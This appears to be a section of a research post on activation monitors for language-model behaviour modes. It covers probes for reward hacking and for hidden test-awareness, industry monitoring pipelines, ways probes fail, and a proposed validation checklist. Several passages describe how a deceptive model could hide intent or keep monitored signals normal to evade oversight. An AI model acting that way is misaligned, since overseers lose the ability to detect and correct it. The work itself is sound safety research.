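The best reason to monitor a model's internal states is that the model may leave relevant information out of its output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its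 output. Other methods supported the finding. Running a whole language model to describe states takes too much compute to do for every token, but the descriptions could help investigate alarms from a monitor that needs less compute.

Such cases may become more common. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

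Reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, is another behaviour that may not be visible in a model's answer. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it efficiently in real time. Such a signal can be useful for monitoring even if changing it wouldn't stop the reward hacking.

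A monitor is harder to validate when it detects a mode that is not visible in the output. A program can find the first Chinese character in a Thai answer, but no similar marker shows when a model began to treat a conversation as a test. Researchers can create examples, for instance by telling the model that it is being tested, but these may differ from cases that arise naturally.

### Monitors in use

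AI companies already use activation monitors, mostly as one layer among several. Work by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google uses to detect cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini. These probes monitor what users ask for, so they would not detect a change in the model's persona after a harmless prompt. Kramár and colleagues suggest probes on the model's own output as future work.

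OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that checks the company's internal traffic first with activation probes, then with a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. This order suits rare events, for which false alarms can outnumber true ones, because the probes need the least compute and can cover all the traffic, while the later stages can remove the probes' false alarms.

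Anthropic is starting to base production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly says that many monitoring techniques across the field are new, and that researchers do not understand their effectiveness and limits well.

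None of these companies appears to have described a deployed monitor based on a feature known to select a mode. Their deployed systems show that activation monitoring is practical at scale, but they aren't evidence that a feature such as the Assistant Axis would make a good monitor.

### A perfect score for the wrong reason

A monitor's most basic failure is to measure something that merely accompanied the mode in its training data. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* illustrates this with Qwen3-14B, run in non-thinking mode on 750 problems: 250 deductive problems from a logic test, 250 inductive problems from a set of science questions, and 250 abductive problems, which ask for the better explanation of two observations. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

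However, each type came from a different dataset. A probe trained to identify the dataset was also perfect, because its labels divided the problems in the same way. The abductive problems had two answer options, while the others had four. Accuracy remained nearly perfect on the two sets with four options, so the number of options wasn't the only clue. Those two sets differed in vocabulary, sentence structure and subject.

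To remove the effect of format, the study used a regression to predict each state from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's answer. It then subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The study concludes that the separation came entirely from format.

That conclusion is too strong, because the correction would also have removed a real difference in reasoning. Suppose deductive reasoning raises a projection to an average of 5, while the other two types average 2. Subtracting each dataset's average leaves all three averages at zero, even though the difference came from reasoning and not format. The study acknowledges that the correction may have removed genuine signal, and suggests repeating it without the dataset labels. For now, its data can't separate reasoning from format, so the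 perfect score isn't evidence that the probe detects reasoning either.

Two further tests found little sign of separate reasoning modes. The study compared the model's written solutions with descriptions of each type of reasoning, and the closest description was the intended one in 42.5% of cases, not far above chance. The researchers also steered the model from one type towards another on at most 15 problems that it had previously got wrong. It then solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives

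*p* = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) ≈ 0.286

A result at least this good would therefore often occur by chance. But with so few problems, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

A monitor trained on such data might raise an alarm whenever a user pastes in a quiz with two options. Matched training data reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, as Ye and colleagues found with their role probes.

Text monitors make similar mistakes. Wang's system raised false alarms on automatic system messages because they shared technical words with the descriptions of bad habits. A filter for these messages removed an estimated 80% of the false alarms. Rewriting the descriptions from general maxims into first-person sentences about specific tasks raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.51, about as good as guessing, to 0.79.

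### New inputs and retrained models

A probe can detect the right property in one setting and fail in another. The million-token prompts are an extreme case. The probe selected for Gemini also missed about three times as many multi-turn attacks as short ones, even though its training included both kinds. No design that Kramár and colleagues tested was best on every kind of input.

Sometimes the feature still works but its scale changes, as with the Assistant Axis in languages other than English. A separate threshold for each language helps only if there is enough ordinary traffic in that language to set it.

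Retraining can also change the mode's direction. Suppose a mode originally moves the state 10 units along *v*, and the monitor's threshold is 8. If retraining turns the direction so that its cosine similarity with *v* is 0.7, a 10-unit movement measures only 7 units along *v*. The monitor does not trigger, even though the mode is as strong as before.

Features can survive further training, as SAE features from GPT-4o's base model did, or disappear during it, as most of the German detectors in Pythia-70M did. No published study seems to follow one fixed mode monitor through several updates of a deployed model. A developer can at least run the same labelled texts through each new version and check whether the projections have changed.

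### A quiet feature

A model can enter a mode while the monitored feature stays inactive, because other components can carry the same information, as may happen with French in the larger Pythia models. If a tenth of mode changes happen through a component that the monitor doesn't cover, the monitor can't catch more than 90% of changes at any threshold without raising alarms at random.

GPT-4o has behaved unusually despite an unremarkable reading on its toxic persona feature, and Qwen has done so despite an unremarkable reading on the Assistant Axis.

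The best feature for steering may be a poor monitor, because it only has to be sufficient to cause the mode, whereas a monitor has to change whenever the mode does, however the mode arises. For example, the ordinary activation of Liu's Chinese neuron might be a poor guide to the output language.

A feature can correlate with a mode without affecting it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists as one of the field's problems that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. A monitor can use a correlation as long as it holds, but the feature and the mode may stop changing together when conditions change. Testing whether a feature is causal therefore helps to judge how far to trust it as a monitor, even if nobody plans to steer with it.

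### Harm in an ordinary mode

Even a perfect mode monitor would miss harm that doesn't involve a change of mode. For example, an assistant can give the wrong dose of a medicine in the same polite tone as correct advice. The projection on the Assistant Axis accounts for only part of the variation in harmful answers, and a monitor based on it wouldn't detect the wrong dose.

Harmful and harmless cybersecurity content can be very similar. The Gemini tests included harmless requests to explain how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and harmful requests to explain how to carry out a similar attack. Both may lead to a technical explanation in English, with code, from the usual Assistant. A feature that selects the language, the use of code or the Assistant persona would have the same value in both cases, so security experts had to label the examples by what the user was asking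 for.

A content monitor can address this problem, but it needs different training data and makes different mistakes. Combining it with a mode monitor would help most when the mode changes how to interpret the content. For example, a threat may be harmless in a story the user requested but alarming when the model addresses it to the user.

### When nobody has found the feature

Many modes, even easily recognised ones such as JSON output, have no known feature to monitor. A feature for a dangerous mode may be harder to find because researchers have few examples of it, and a well-trained model may refuse to produce more examples, as gpt-oss-20b did.

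The toxic persona feature gives some reason for optimism, since it responded to small amounts of bad training data. But researchers found it by studying models they already knew were misaligned. A developer looking for an unfamiliar mode has no such models to compare with ordinary ones.

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda argues that interpretability has deep problems of its own, so reading a model's internal state won't necessarily work even where reading its output fails because a deceptive model can write whatever people want to read. A model trained or prompted to defeat a monitor may also keep the monitored signal within its normal range. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, particularly if nobody knows how often the monitor misses the mode.

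### Tests before anyone relies on a monitor

A mode monitor should pass these tests before a developer uses it to make decisions:

1. *Matched text.* The signal should follow the mode when the content and format stay the same, and remain stable when only the content or format changes. The data should include pairs that break the usual associations, such as a German legal text and a German joke.
2. *A text baseline.* A classifier that reads only the text should receive the same labelled examples. The internal monitor should then be more accurate, earlier or cheaper, or find cases that the text doesn't reveal.
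3. *False alarms on real traffic.* The developer should measure these per answer, with separate results for different languages, lengths and uses. If a monitor raises no alarms on *n* ordinary answers, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 answers without an alarm.
4. *Missed cases.* At a rate of 0.74%, collecting 100 natural changes of mode takes about 13,500 answers. Rarer modes require deliberately created examples, and the developer should report those results separately.
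5. *Lead time.* If the monitor is meant to give early warning, only alarms before the change should count. De Negri and colleagues' comparison with randomly timed alarms would show whether the warnings are better than chance.
6. *Other routes.* Researchers should suppress the feature and try to produce the mode in other ways, such as through a prompt, earlier conversation or fine-tuning. If the mode appears while the feature is quiet, the monitor needs more features.
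7. *Updates.* The developer should repeat the tests after each change to the model, the chat template or the system prompt, and set the threshold again if the ordinary readings have moved.
8. *The whole response.* The final test should include the second check and the people who handle its alarms. A monitor that detects a change in milliseconds gives little protection if an agent can delete the files before anyone responds.
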